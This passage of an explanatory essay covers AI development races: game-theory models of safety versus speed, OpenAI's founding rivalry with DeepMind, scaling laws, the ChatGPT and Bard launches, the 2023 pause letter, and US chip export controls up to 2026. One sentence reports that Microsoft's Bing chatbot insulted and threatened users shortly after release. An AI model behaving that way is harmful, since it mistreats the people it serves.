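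This effect is separate from discounting, which the model leaves out. Careful developers can earn income from the market while they work towards a distant prize, but when the prize is close, it is worth far more than anything the market pays. In this example, a developer that is equally likely to face a safe or a careless rival does better by being careless once fewer than about 2,300 rounds remain. At that point the prize, spread over the remaining rounds, is slightly larger than the market's value per round. If the market is scaled up to $100 billion a year and the race has five years to go, carelessness is the better choice for any prize above about $540 billion. A developer that expects superintelligence would probably value the prize far more highly, though the other values in the example are only illustrative.

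Han and colleagues do not assume that developers calculate all this. They simulate a population of 100 in which developers tend to copy whoever is earning more. In a large population of this kind, a strategy is more likely to take over if it earns more against an even mix of safe and careless rivals. When the goal is near, b and c hardly matter and one can ignore them. Against such a mix, the safe strategy's two payoffs add up to B/(2W), and the careless strategy's add up to (1 − p_r) × 3sB/(2W). Safety therefore spreads only if

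p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

To find out what would be best for the developers as a group, one compares a pair of safe developers, who get B/(2W) each, with a careless pair, who get (1 − p_r)sB/(2W) each. Safety is better for the group if

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

With s = 1.5, the two thresholds for the chance of disaster are 78% and 33%. Above 78%, developers choose safety without being told to, and regulation adds little. Between 33% and 78%, they neglect safety although they would all gain from it, so a rule that binds everyone helps them. Below 33%, the extra speed is worth the risk to them, and compulsory safety lowers their earnings.

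When the goal is very far away, the prize stops mattering, and the outcome depends mainly on the chance that a careless developer gets caught. With the values above, two careless developers earn more than two safe ones as long as the chance of disaster is below 33% (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence). But safety spreads even with no chance of disaster, because a safe developer takes the whole market whenever customers catch its careless rival. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking when the goal is distant, for instance by monitoring less.

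That advice depends on measuring social welfare as the developers' average payoff. In the basic model, a disaster harms only the careless developer. An extension spreads the harm to its competitors, but the model never counts harm to the public. A rule that costs developers money could still be worthwhile if a disaster would affect everybody, so the model is better evidence that regulation can help than that it can harm.

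Some of the simulated developers use a conditional strategy: they start out safe and then copy their rival's previous move. The threat of retaliation can make carelessness less attractive when the goal is far off. But if the goal is near, conditional developers do no better than those that are always safe, because a careless rival gets ahead in the first round and keeps its lead to the end.

With five developers instead of two, safety spreads in a short race only if the chance of disaster exceeds 94%, though it is better for the group once that chance reaches 33%. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) found that carelessness was much less common in uneven networks than in a population where everyone competes with everyone. In these networks, a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few.

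Han and colleagues hold W fixed throughout the race and don't model developers' timelines, which are beliefs about W and can be wrong. A developer that mistakenly thinks it has 100 rounds to go would presumably behave as if it did. Han and colleagues leave talk about the nearness of AGI to later work. They also leave out the possibility that an accident could set the whole field back and so increase W. Developers in their model can choose only between two speeds, whereas later models, from 2026, let developers adjust their speed while sharing a common hazard.

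### Luck and hidden progress

The team with the best score always wins in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to it. Two states compete, and one whose score is d points higher than its rival's wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−md)),

where exp is the exponential function and m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.3 points, a state wins 57% of the time if m is 1, 86% if m is 6, and almost always if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model turns back into the one from 2013.

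Decisive races are generally more dangerous because a small shortcut greatly increases the chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether states should know each other's capabilities. In a simulation with µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness, m, was above about 6. When luck matters more, even close rivals gain little by cutting corners, and public knowledge shows where a state stands when it might otherwise have taken risks for fear of being behind. The warning about information in *Racing to the Precipice* therefore applies mainly to races in which a small lead decides the winner.

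Emery-Xu and colleagues connect m with timelines. They think states that expect rapid progress probably also believe the race is decisive, and give the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could say how much any extra effort would help. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for American officials to forecast when they would have a bomb, and spending rose steeply.

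The connection is plausible, but speed and predictability are different. A company may expect automated AI research within a year without knowing whose method will get there first, which is a short timeline with a low m. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress could lead states to take needless risks. Their example was the excitement over large language models at a time when surveyed experts put human-level AI decades away. That example is less convincing now, but the warning still applies to any forecast that makes a race look more decisive than it is.

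Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a state might also cut corners only because it thinks its rival considers the race decisive. Their model can't show this, because m is fixed and both states know it. The model also doesn't let states choose what to reveal, change their budgets or stay out of the race.

The paper offers one historical case for each combination of a small or large gap with public or private knowledge. The missile gap is its example of a large gap with private knowledge, in which a state rushes because it believes it is far behind. That description fits the years after Sputnik better than it fits Kennedy's expansion of 1961. South Africa is the example of a small gap with private knowledge, because it built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. One case for each prediction is enough to illustrate the model but hardly enough to test it.

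In an extension that fits AI better than the basic model, Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the chance of disaster too, as they would if every developer ran dangerous experiments during the race. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own caution and spends less on it. If e = 1, neither state knows any capabilities, and winner and loser affect safety equally, both states choose half the safety level they would choose in the basic model, unless they were already at the maximum.

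### Laggards who gamble

In the 2013 model with public knowledge, disaster is most likely when two teams are level. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) show in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a close race can instead be safer than an uneven one. In their model, unlike the 2013 one, a developer can wait until it understands a technology better.

Two states each have a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and both can see both levels. In every period, a state below level 3 moves up one level with probability α. It can also try to use the technology, either at the limit of its knowledge or in a weaker version that it understands better. Using it at the limit causes a disaster with probability δ₀, and using a version one level below does so with a smaller probability, δ₁. At level 3 the technology is completely safe. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and a disaster −1, which are the 2013 model's payoffs minus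 one.

The laggard's temptation is easiest to see in a simplified case where the laggard has one last chance before the leader wins. Suppose an attempt has a 19% chance of victory, an 11% chance of disaster and a 70% chance of changing nothing. Waiting gives the laggard −e, while trying gives it −0.11 − 0.70e on average, so trying is better whenever e is above 0.37. If the laggard is so weak that its chance of victory is only 1%, e must be above 0.92 for trying to be better.

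The full model has the same pattern. A laggard gambles if it badly wants to avoid losing and has a reasonable chance of success. If it catches up, the danger falls, because it can get the same performance from a technology it now understands better. A laggard with little chance of winning, or one that doesn't much mind losing, holds back, so catching up raises the danger. Stafford and colleagues compare the gambler to a runner who is too far behind to win fairly but close enough to win by cheating. Their prediction differs from the patent-race models, in which effort peaks when rivals are level, but fits the results of the laboratory game where players who fell behind tended to take more unsafe steps.

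Safety research can also raise the overall chance of disaster in this model. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, with e = 0.3, both states avoid the riskiest versions if δ₀ is just above 20%. If researchers reduce δ₀ to just below 17%, both states always use the most powerful version they have, and the overall chance of disaster rises. Further safety improvements then lower that chance again. The problem is smaller between bitter enemies, who are more likely to be using the riskiest versions already.

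The parameter α represents the expected advance, and raising it has two opposite effects. A safe version is likely to arrive sooner, which encourages waiting, but the rival is also likely to have it sooner. Stafford and colleagues prove their result about laggards when α is either low enough or high enough, so the model does not imply that faster progress always makes laggards more reckless. The model also leaves out spending, since neither state can raise its own α. Where several equilibria exist, Stafford and colleagues study the least dangerous one, so real states that fail to coordinate could face more risk than these results suggest.

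### When cooperation is stable

Most of these models ask how much safety developers choose on their own. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three were at OpenAI, ask when a company would keep to a shared standard. Let a be its payoff if both companies develop responsibly, b if only it does, c if only its rival does, and d if neither does. If it thinks its rival will be responsible with probability p, cooperating is rational when

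pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

Trust helps by raising p. Higher payoffs for mutual responsibility (a) and for being responsible when the other developer is not (b) also help, as do lower payoffs for cheating (c) and for mutual carelessness (d).

In Han and colleagues' model, with 100 rounds of the race to go, a company earns 51 per round if both companies are careful, 1.8 if only it is careful, 60.5 if only its rival is, and 30.6 if neither is. A company therefore earns more by being careless even if it is certain that its rival will be careful. If a regulator fines careless companies 20 per round, the payoffs for carelessness fall to 40.5 against a careful rival and 10.6 against a careless one. Being careful is then rational for a company that is at least 46% sure its rival will be careful too. Above a fine of about 29, being careful is best whatever the rival does. Companies that distrust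 each other therefore need a heavier fine than those that already trust each other to some extent.

Drug companies also profit from being first, but they do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is largely because of penalties and market pressure. Voluntary schemes have a mixed record. A body that inspects American nuclear power plants has done better than the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, perhaps because it is backed by a government regulator that can impose real sanctions.

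An expected advance can undermine cooperation by promising a lasting advantage to whoever gets there first, which raises c and lowers b. Close competition makes this worse, because a little cheating may be enough to take the lead. Rapid progress also leaves fewer chances to build trust or punish cheating, which makes the situation more like a game that the companies play only once. Courts and customers may react too slowly to matter, and no court can make a company pay in full for a catastrophe that costs more than everything the company owns.

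All this assumes that coming first is valuable, but Askell and colleagues note that later entrants do better in many industries. They also treat cooperation as all or nothing, and assume that companies can tell whether a rival is keeping its word. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI, where a company could shorten its tests by a week without outsiders noticing.

A leader may also be able to trade discoveries for a rival's restraint. In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), the laggard gives up one dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This agreement can hold without outside enforcement, but when the prize is large, it can prevent a race only for some sizes of lead.

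## Company rivalry from the founding of OpenAI to ChatGPT, 2014 to 2023

In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams cut more corners the more they would mind a rival winning. OpenAI's founders very much did not want Google to win. Google had bought DeepMind, a London company that aimed to build AGI, in January 2014. Elon Musk, a co-founder, later sued OpenAI for turning from a nonprofit into a profit-making business, and the lawsuit made many of the founders' private emails public. A jury rejected his claims in May 2026 because he had filed them too late (Fortune, 2026), so the trial never settled whose version of the history is right.

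### Fear of DeepMind

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that if so, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. In a second email that June, he said that safety should be a basic requirement. Both emails appear in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

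Rivalry raised OpenAI's costs before it had done any research. Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them to announce $1 billion, because the smaller figure would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. The nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors, according to *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024). In December 2015 Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make his new recruits very large counteroffers. The day after its launch, OpenAI raised the pay of everyone on the founding team from $175,000 to $275,000.

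In February 2016, Musk feared that DeepMind would create a "deep mind". He thought the chance would probably pass 10% within two or three years, though perhaps not 50%, and said it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. Robert McNamara had planned American missile forces on much the same principle, which led the United States to build too many missiles.

Two years later Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk and his go-between with OpenAI, urged him to find a way to slow down Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Musk doubted he could do so in any meaningful way, according to messages quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*.

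### The case for capital

OpenAI feared DeepMind, but at first it did not expect to need billions of dollars to compete. In February 2016 its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Musk that the field lacked key ideas, and that large computer clusters were worth having but mattered less than talented people. By June 2017 he thought that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and that the smallest cluster a serious competitor needed had become 10 to 100 times larger. A month later, when OpenAI had 600 GPUs, the chips used to train AI, he asked for 5,000. He estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, had about 100,000.

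These emails are in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, also published by OpenAI (2024). Sutskever's argument depended on AGI arriving soon. He wrote that within four years an overnight experiment might use enough computing power to produce AGI, given the right algorithm, and that finding the algorithm might take two to four more years. He expected AGI to need less than $10 billion of hardware. He also expected robotics to be "completely solved" by 2020, which was badly wrong.

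In August 2017 an OpenAI program beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk called this "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step, and the founders spent the following weeks negotiating the terms of a for-profit company. The talks failed because Musk wanted control. Sutskever and Brockman told him that they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis, and that they did not want to build a structure that would let Musk become the dictator instead.

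By January 2018 Musk was predicting OpenAI's "certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might come within ten years, and that these people were much keener to invest than to donate. His reply is unusually direct evidence that expecting AGI soon attracted money, and it helps explain why OpenAI found it hard to remain a nonprofit. Musk left in February. OpenAI published a charter that April promising to help a rival in some circumstances, set up a capped-profit company in March 2019, and received $1 billion from Microsoft that July.

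Microsoft was worried about Google too. In June 2019 its technology chief, Kevin Scott, emailed chief executive Satya Nadella that Microsoft was several years behind its competitors in large-scale machine learning. Nadella forwarded the email to his finance chief, saying it was why he wanted the OpenAI deal. The exchange became public through an antitrust case against Google, so neither man was writing to impress investors.

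The OpenAI emails were also private, but their writers had other interests. Musk made his gloomiest forecasts when he wanted OpenAI to merge with Tesla, his car company. Brockman and Sutskever admitted in September 2017 that they had let the prospect of a financial return within two or three years drive their decisions. At the trial, Brockman acknowledged that his stake may now be worth more than $20 billion, according to Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026). So although fear of DeepMind is a well-documented reason for founding OpenAI, it is only part of the reason for turning it into a business.

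OpenAI's founders were worried about a race to build AGI, but they responded by adding a competitor. Like the Allies who feared a German atomic bomb, they overestimated how close their rival was, since DeepMind was nowhere near AGI in 2018. But Google did have far more chips and researchers, so the founders were wrong mainly about the date.

### Scaling laws

Sutskever's belief in computing power was still mostly intuition. Dario Amodei, who joined OpenAI in 2016, had formed a similar view while working on speech recognition at China's Baidu. He recalls in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* that models kept improving as he gave them more data, more layers and longer training, while experts insisted on the need for better algorithms. In January 2020 he and his colleagues published measurements in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues,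 2020).

A language model gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next in a text. If it gave the piece that actually came next a probability p, its error on that piece is −ln p, and the average of these errors is its loss. Kaplan and colleagues found that with enough data and a well-chosen model size, the loss L falls with computing power C according to

L = (C₀/C)^0.05,

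where C₀ is a constant. Suppose that a model has a loss of 3.00. The table shows what more computing power would do to it, together with the typical probability (e^−L) that the model gives to the correct next piece.

| Computing power | Loss | Typical probability of the correct piece |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 3.00 | 5% |
| 10× | 2.67 | 7% |
| 100× | 2.38 | 9% |
| 1,000× | 2.12 | 12% |

Every tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by about 11%, so halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing power. As long as nothing else is in short supply, every tenfold increase in parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) cuts the loss by about 16%, and every tenfold increase in data cuts it by about 20%. Amodei compares computing power, model size and data to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, which stops when any one of them runs out.

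These returns are predictable, though they look poor. A laboratory that trusts the scaling laws can use small test runs to estimate what the next improvement will cost, whereas one that needs a new idea can't tell an investor when the idea will come or how much money it will take. OpenAI later predicted the loss of GPT-4 from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power. The change resembled one in 1942, when American officials could first estimate how much uranium a bomb would need. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' terms, scaling laws made the race look more decisive, because extra effort produced a more certain gain. Anyone with enough money could buy the same gain, so richer rivals became a greater threat.

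Scaling laws predicted a model's loss, but nobody knew in advance which abilities a lower loss would bring. Ideas also continued to matter, as well as scale. In 2022 DeepMind trained Chinchilla, which was a quarter of the size of its earlier model Gopher, on more than four times as much data. Chinchilla performed better with about the same computing power, which showed that developers had been making their models too large for the data they used.

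Spending on training rose. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* estimated that the computing power used to train GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, cost about $4 million. It estimated $12 million for Google's PaLM in 2022 and $78 million for GPT-4 in 2023. In late 2024, Amodei guessed that leading companies were working at a scale of roughly $1 billion, and he expected them to try to build $100 billion computing clusters by 2027.

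It is much less clear that the 2020 paper caused this. The research organisation Epoch AI found that the computing power used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, a trend well established before the paper appeared. Microsoft's first billion dollars came six months before the paper, and Sutskever's request for 5,000 GPUs more than two years before. The paper quantified a belief that OpenAI had already acted on. It probably did more to persuade people outside the company, as did GPT-3 a few months later, but this took time. Google published PaLM almost two years after GPT-3.

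### Why Anthropic's founders left

Amodei led the work on GPT-3, then left OpenAI at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues, and founded Anthropic. In Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), he says the group believed more strongly than most people at OpenAI that models would keep improving with more computing power, almost without end. He says they were also more convinced that scaling alone would not give models good values, so safety needed separate work.

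OpenAI shared the first belief and said it shared the second, so these two beliefs don't fully explain the split. Amodei has since denied that he left because of the Microsoft deal or because he disliked selling products. In a 2025 podcast interview, summarised by The Decoder, he said he had stopped trusting that OpenAI's leaders were sincere. In private notes quoted by Tech Brew, he wrote more bluntly, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." The private and public accounts agree, which makes it less likely that he invented the complaint to promote his company.

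A *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reprinted by To Vima, describes years of quarrels at OpenAI over credit, promotions and whether Brockman could work on language models. When Altman asked Amodei to stay, Amodei demanded to report directly to the board and said he could not work with Brockman. Amodei apparently cared at least as much about who would make the decisions as about what OpenAI believed. In his last weeks there, he wrote a memo that contrasted companies that sell products with companies that serve the public good, and recommended a mix of 25% of the first and 75% of the second.

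Anthropic's founders reasoned much as Altman had in 2015, although their company, unlike OpenAI, did not begin with the fear that one particular rival would reach AGI first. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* summarises half of their thesis as the view that powerful AI is coming whether or not safety-minded companies are at the frontier. Amodei hoped to start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy good practices to avoid looking irresponsible. He says this happened with interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, after Anthropic invested in it without a product in mind.

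A company also has to keep up with the frontier before its rivals will care what it does, and scaling laws made that expensive. In April 2023 the news site TechCrunch reported on a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. A lead like that would give companies a strong reason to race. Fundraising documents are weak evidence of what a company believes, but this one shows what Anthropic thought would persuade investors.

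### ChatGPT

Anthropic could have released a chatbot before OpenAI did. It finished training the first version of Claude in spring 2022, and later said that it had chosen to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI may have been racing against this withheld product. According to a November 2023 article in *The Atlantic* by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel, OpenAI's leaders heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and hurried to release one of their own.

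In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Altman proposed giving away a model about as capable as GPT-3 before Stability AI or another company did. He thought this would discourage similar releases and make it harder for new projects to raise money. OpenAI had low expectations for ChatGPT. It had shelved the chatbot that autumn but revived it after other products failed to catch on internally and image generators became popular. It launched ChatGPT on 30 November as a research preview. A million people signed up in five days, which surprised OpenAI's staff.

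| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2021 | Google announces LaMDA, a language model built for conversation |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 21 December 2022 | *The New York Times* reports that Google's managers have declared a "code red" |
| 23 January 2023 | Microsoft announces a further investment in OpenAI, reportedly $10 billion |
| 6 February 2023 | Google announces Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA |
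| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft opens a preview of its Bing search engine with an OpenAI chatbot |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, and Anthropic releases Claude |
| 21 March 2023 | Google opens Bard to users in the United States and Britain |
| 20 April 2023 | Google merges Google Brain and DeepMind under Hassabis |

A code red is an emergency order to move staff to an urgent problem, and OpenAI declared one of its own in 2025 after Google had caught up. But when ChatGPT was released, Google already had the capability it demonstrated. Google had announced LaMDA 18 months earlier, and the first Bard ran on a small version of that model. In December 2022 Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told employees that a wrong answer would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's, so Google had to be more careful.

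Google learned that hundreds of millions of people might want a chatbot despite its mistakes, and that a rival would release one before fixing them. Demand alone might have led Google to launch Bard eventually, but the rush is harder to explain without rivals. Google announced Bard one day before Microsoft's event. Its advertisement for Bard contained an error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

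The pressure also affected safety work. *The New York Times* reported in January 2023 that Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept in a release, and to speed up its reviews of whether products were fair and ethical. Bloomberg reported in April that the head of one review team had overruled her staff's finding that Bard was not ready. She said she had passed the matter on to senior managers, who decided to proceed with a limited launch. These press accounts rely partly on unhappy employees, but they describe Google changing its procedures while its model stayed nearly the same.

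Unlike Google, Microsoft had little to lose in search and a lot to gain, much like the laggard that gambles in Stafford and colleagues' model. Google's search business earned about $162 billion in 2022, while Bing had only a few per cent of the market, and Microsoft told investors that each extra percentage point of search advertising was worth about $2 billion a year. Within days of its release, the Bing chatbot was insulting and threatening some users. Microsoft limited conversations to five turns but did not withdraw the product.

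The merger of Google's two laboratories had a longer-lasting effect. The laboratories had competed for the same chips for years, and DeepMind had sought more independence from Google. Rivalry with OpenAI tied Hassabis more closely to Google and put him in charge of the combined laboratory. OpenAI's founders had feared something close to this in 2015.

Metaculus's expected date for AGI moved more than 25 years earlier at about this time, but the threat to search was reason enough for Google's code red, even if nobody there expected AGI soon. Google's response to ChatGPT is therefore good evidence that a rival's behaviour can change the pace of releases, but weak evidence about the effect of timelines.

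### The pause letter of March 2023

OpenAI had considered whether GPT-4 would make rivals hurry. According to the safety document it published with the model, it asked expert forecasters how the manner of release might affect the speed of the whole field. They predicted that waiting another six months or launching more quietly would reduce the acceleration, though OpenAI added that its experience with ChatGPT had shown how little a quiet launch might help. OpenAI had already tested the model for more than six months before releasing it on 14 March.

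Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called for a public and verifiable pause that included all key developers, and for governments to impose one if the developers could not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outside auditors to check. Other AI research could continue.

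More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Musk also signed, although OpenAI says he started his own AI company, xAI, that same month. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. By September 2026, executives and researchers at such companies were asking governments and rivals to impose restraint, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

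No leading developer announced a pause, and no government ordered one. In April 2023 Altman said that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI may therefore have met the letter's main request for a while without agreeing to it. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, a model intended to compete with GPT-4.

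The letter's terms gave OpenAI, as the leader, little reason to accept. A ceiling at the level of GPT-4 would have stopped it from moving ahead while allowing everyone else to catch up. In Armstrong and colleagues' full-information model, a smaller lead also means less safety once the race resumes, unless the new rules bind everyone. The letter included no way to check what each company was training and no penalty for cheating. Under the condition in Askell and colleagues' paper, a company would have had to trust its rivals a great deal to pause, only weeks after Google and Microsoft had shown how quickly they would respond to each other. Critics such as Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also said that a pause would simply help China.

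Developers' expectations about when AI would become dangerous probably mattered as well. In July 2023 Amodei put the chance that AI would go badly wrong at perhaps 10% or 20%, but he told Fortune that the existential risks were "not happening today" and that nobody should "freak out". A company that expects the danger to come later has less reason to pause for six months now. In May, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but the statement did not call for a slowdown.

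## Governments and the expected date of superintelligence, 2022 to 2026

When critics of the pause letter warned that it would help China, the US government was already trying to slow China down. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licences to sell China the best chips for training AI, and it planned to refuse most applications. The main changes since then are listed below, and many of them appear in Freethink's *Governing AGI* and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

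| Date | Change to US chip controls |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the best AI chips and for some chip-making machines |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits, covering chips that Nvidia had redesigned for China |
| December 2024 | Limits on fast memory chips and on more chip-making machines |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that also covers some model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) |
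| May 2025 | The Trump administration says it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres abroad that rent a lot of computing power to Chinese companies |

### What Biden's officials expected

The first controls came about eight weeks before ChatGPT. According to a discussion in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, people inside AI companies already believed in scaling laws, but few others did. ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* credits a small White House team with acting early. According to WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*, key officials thought AI was approaching a point where it could give one country major military and economic advantages. Some thought a self-improving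 system or AGI might be close.

The officials' recollections date from after AI had become a national priority, and may make them sound more far-sighted than they were. In a speech in September 2022, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in advanced chips was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible". He gave no dates, but he ran a classified exercise that year that included the possible arrival of AGI, according to *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*. Many supporters of the chip controls probably had no view about AGI. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that there was very little agreement about the policy's goal, and that people could back it simply because it would hurt China.

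The 2022 limit applied to chips that were fast at calculating and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia cut the data-exchange rate to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified chips, the A800 and H800, in China. The bureau dropped the data-exchange test in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

Biden's last big rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), came out days before he left office. His AI adviser, Ben Buchanan, says in *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming* that the administration was building a foundation for something that would arrive after its term, which explains why the rule was so ambitious. The rush to issue it may have had more to do with a new Chinese model, DeepSeek V3. TIME reported that the model's quality strongly suggested that smuggled chips were training some of the world's best AI.

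### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek, a company that grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, released another model, R1, on 20 January 2025. R1 reasons in writing before it answers. OpenAI had released the first well-known model of this kind, a preview of o1, only four months earlier. By DeepSeek's figures, R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a hard American mathematics competition for school students, compared with 79.2% for the full version of o1. DeepSeek let anyone download R1. It charged $2.19 for a million tokens (pieces of text) of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1.

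DeepSeek also published its surprisingly simple method, which was to give a language model problems whose answers a program could check and reward it for correct answers. In an experimental version called R1-Zero, this raised the score in the same competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. Any rival with a good language model could now try the same method, so R1 showed that a lead in reasoning models was hard to keep.

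The figure of less than $6 million that many people heard as R1's cost was for V3, the model R1 was built on. It came from multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and it left out salaries, earlier experiments and the price of the chips. DeepSeek said it had used H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. R1 was therefore evidence of a gap in the first export controls, but only weak evidence about the later ones.

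On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost almost $600 billion in market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day. Investors seem to have feared that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips. Altman said OpenAI would bring some releases forward, and OpenAI launched a new reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January. But he had announced that launch before R1 came out, so it is hard to say whether R1 made OpenAI move faster.

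Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry. Critics of the export controls thought it showed that Chinese engineers had learned to do more with fewer chips because of the controls. Dario Amodei argued that costs had been falling at about this rate for years, and that the controls mattered more than ever because AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology policy in Biden's White House, also based his case for controls on a short timeline. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he said he expected transformative capabilities within three years and thought Chinese developers lacked only hardware.

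### Looser controls under Trump

In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, and in July it said that it would allow them again. In August David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote that predictions of a rapid take-off to superintelligence had been wrong, because the leading models were converging in performance and none was pulling ahead. If he was right, a lead of a few months would not be decisive, and selling chips to China was much less risky. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wanted to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

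The US government had trade and revenue motives for loosening chip export controls, as well as doubts about superintelligence. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) quotes current and former officials who said that export controls had become a lower priority than trade talks. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a chip with more than six times the H20's processing power, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. A rule the next month, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), ended the presumption that the Bureau of Industry and Security would refuse such sales. Sacks's argument made the policy easier to defend, but the government might have adopted it for trade and revenue alone.

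PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the bureau had approved sales of 879,868 chips of this class to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of what Nvidia and its competitor AMD had requested. Not all of these sales went through. Nvidia described its shipments as limited, and in November it said they had stopped.

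Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (February 2026) defended the looser policy. It argued that AI progress had reached a plateau, and that without a clear path to superintelligence, strict controls might not work and would cut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. AI progress later in 2026 refuted the claim about a plateau, but the rest of the argument still deserves serious consideration. Controls hold China back only until it can make enough good chips of its own, and they give it a reason to learn faster. They are most useful if the decisive years come before China reaches that point.

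### The remote access rule

Chinese companies can train models on chips they don't own, for example by renting a data centre in Malaysia and using it over the internet. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that in May 2026 the bureau confirmed that the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed licences to buy advanced chips, but renting remained a way round the rules. In July a White House official, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that he also accused it of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one, in this case Anthropic's Fable.

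Under the rule that took effect on 19 November, exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of processing performance. A chip's rating in these units is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H200 is rated at nearly 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H200s. That is roughly a tenth of the computing power of the 25,000 older chips that CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says OpenAI needed to train GPT-4. Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

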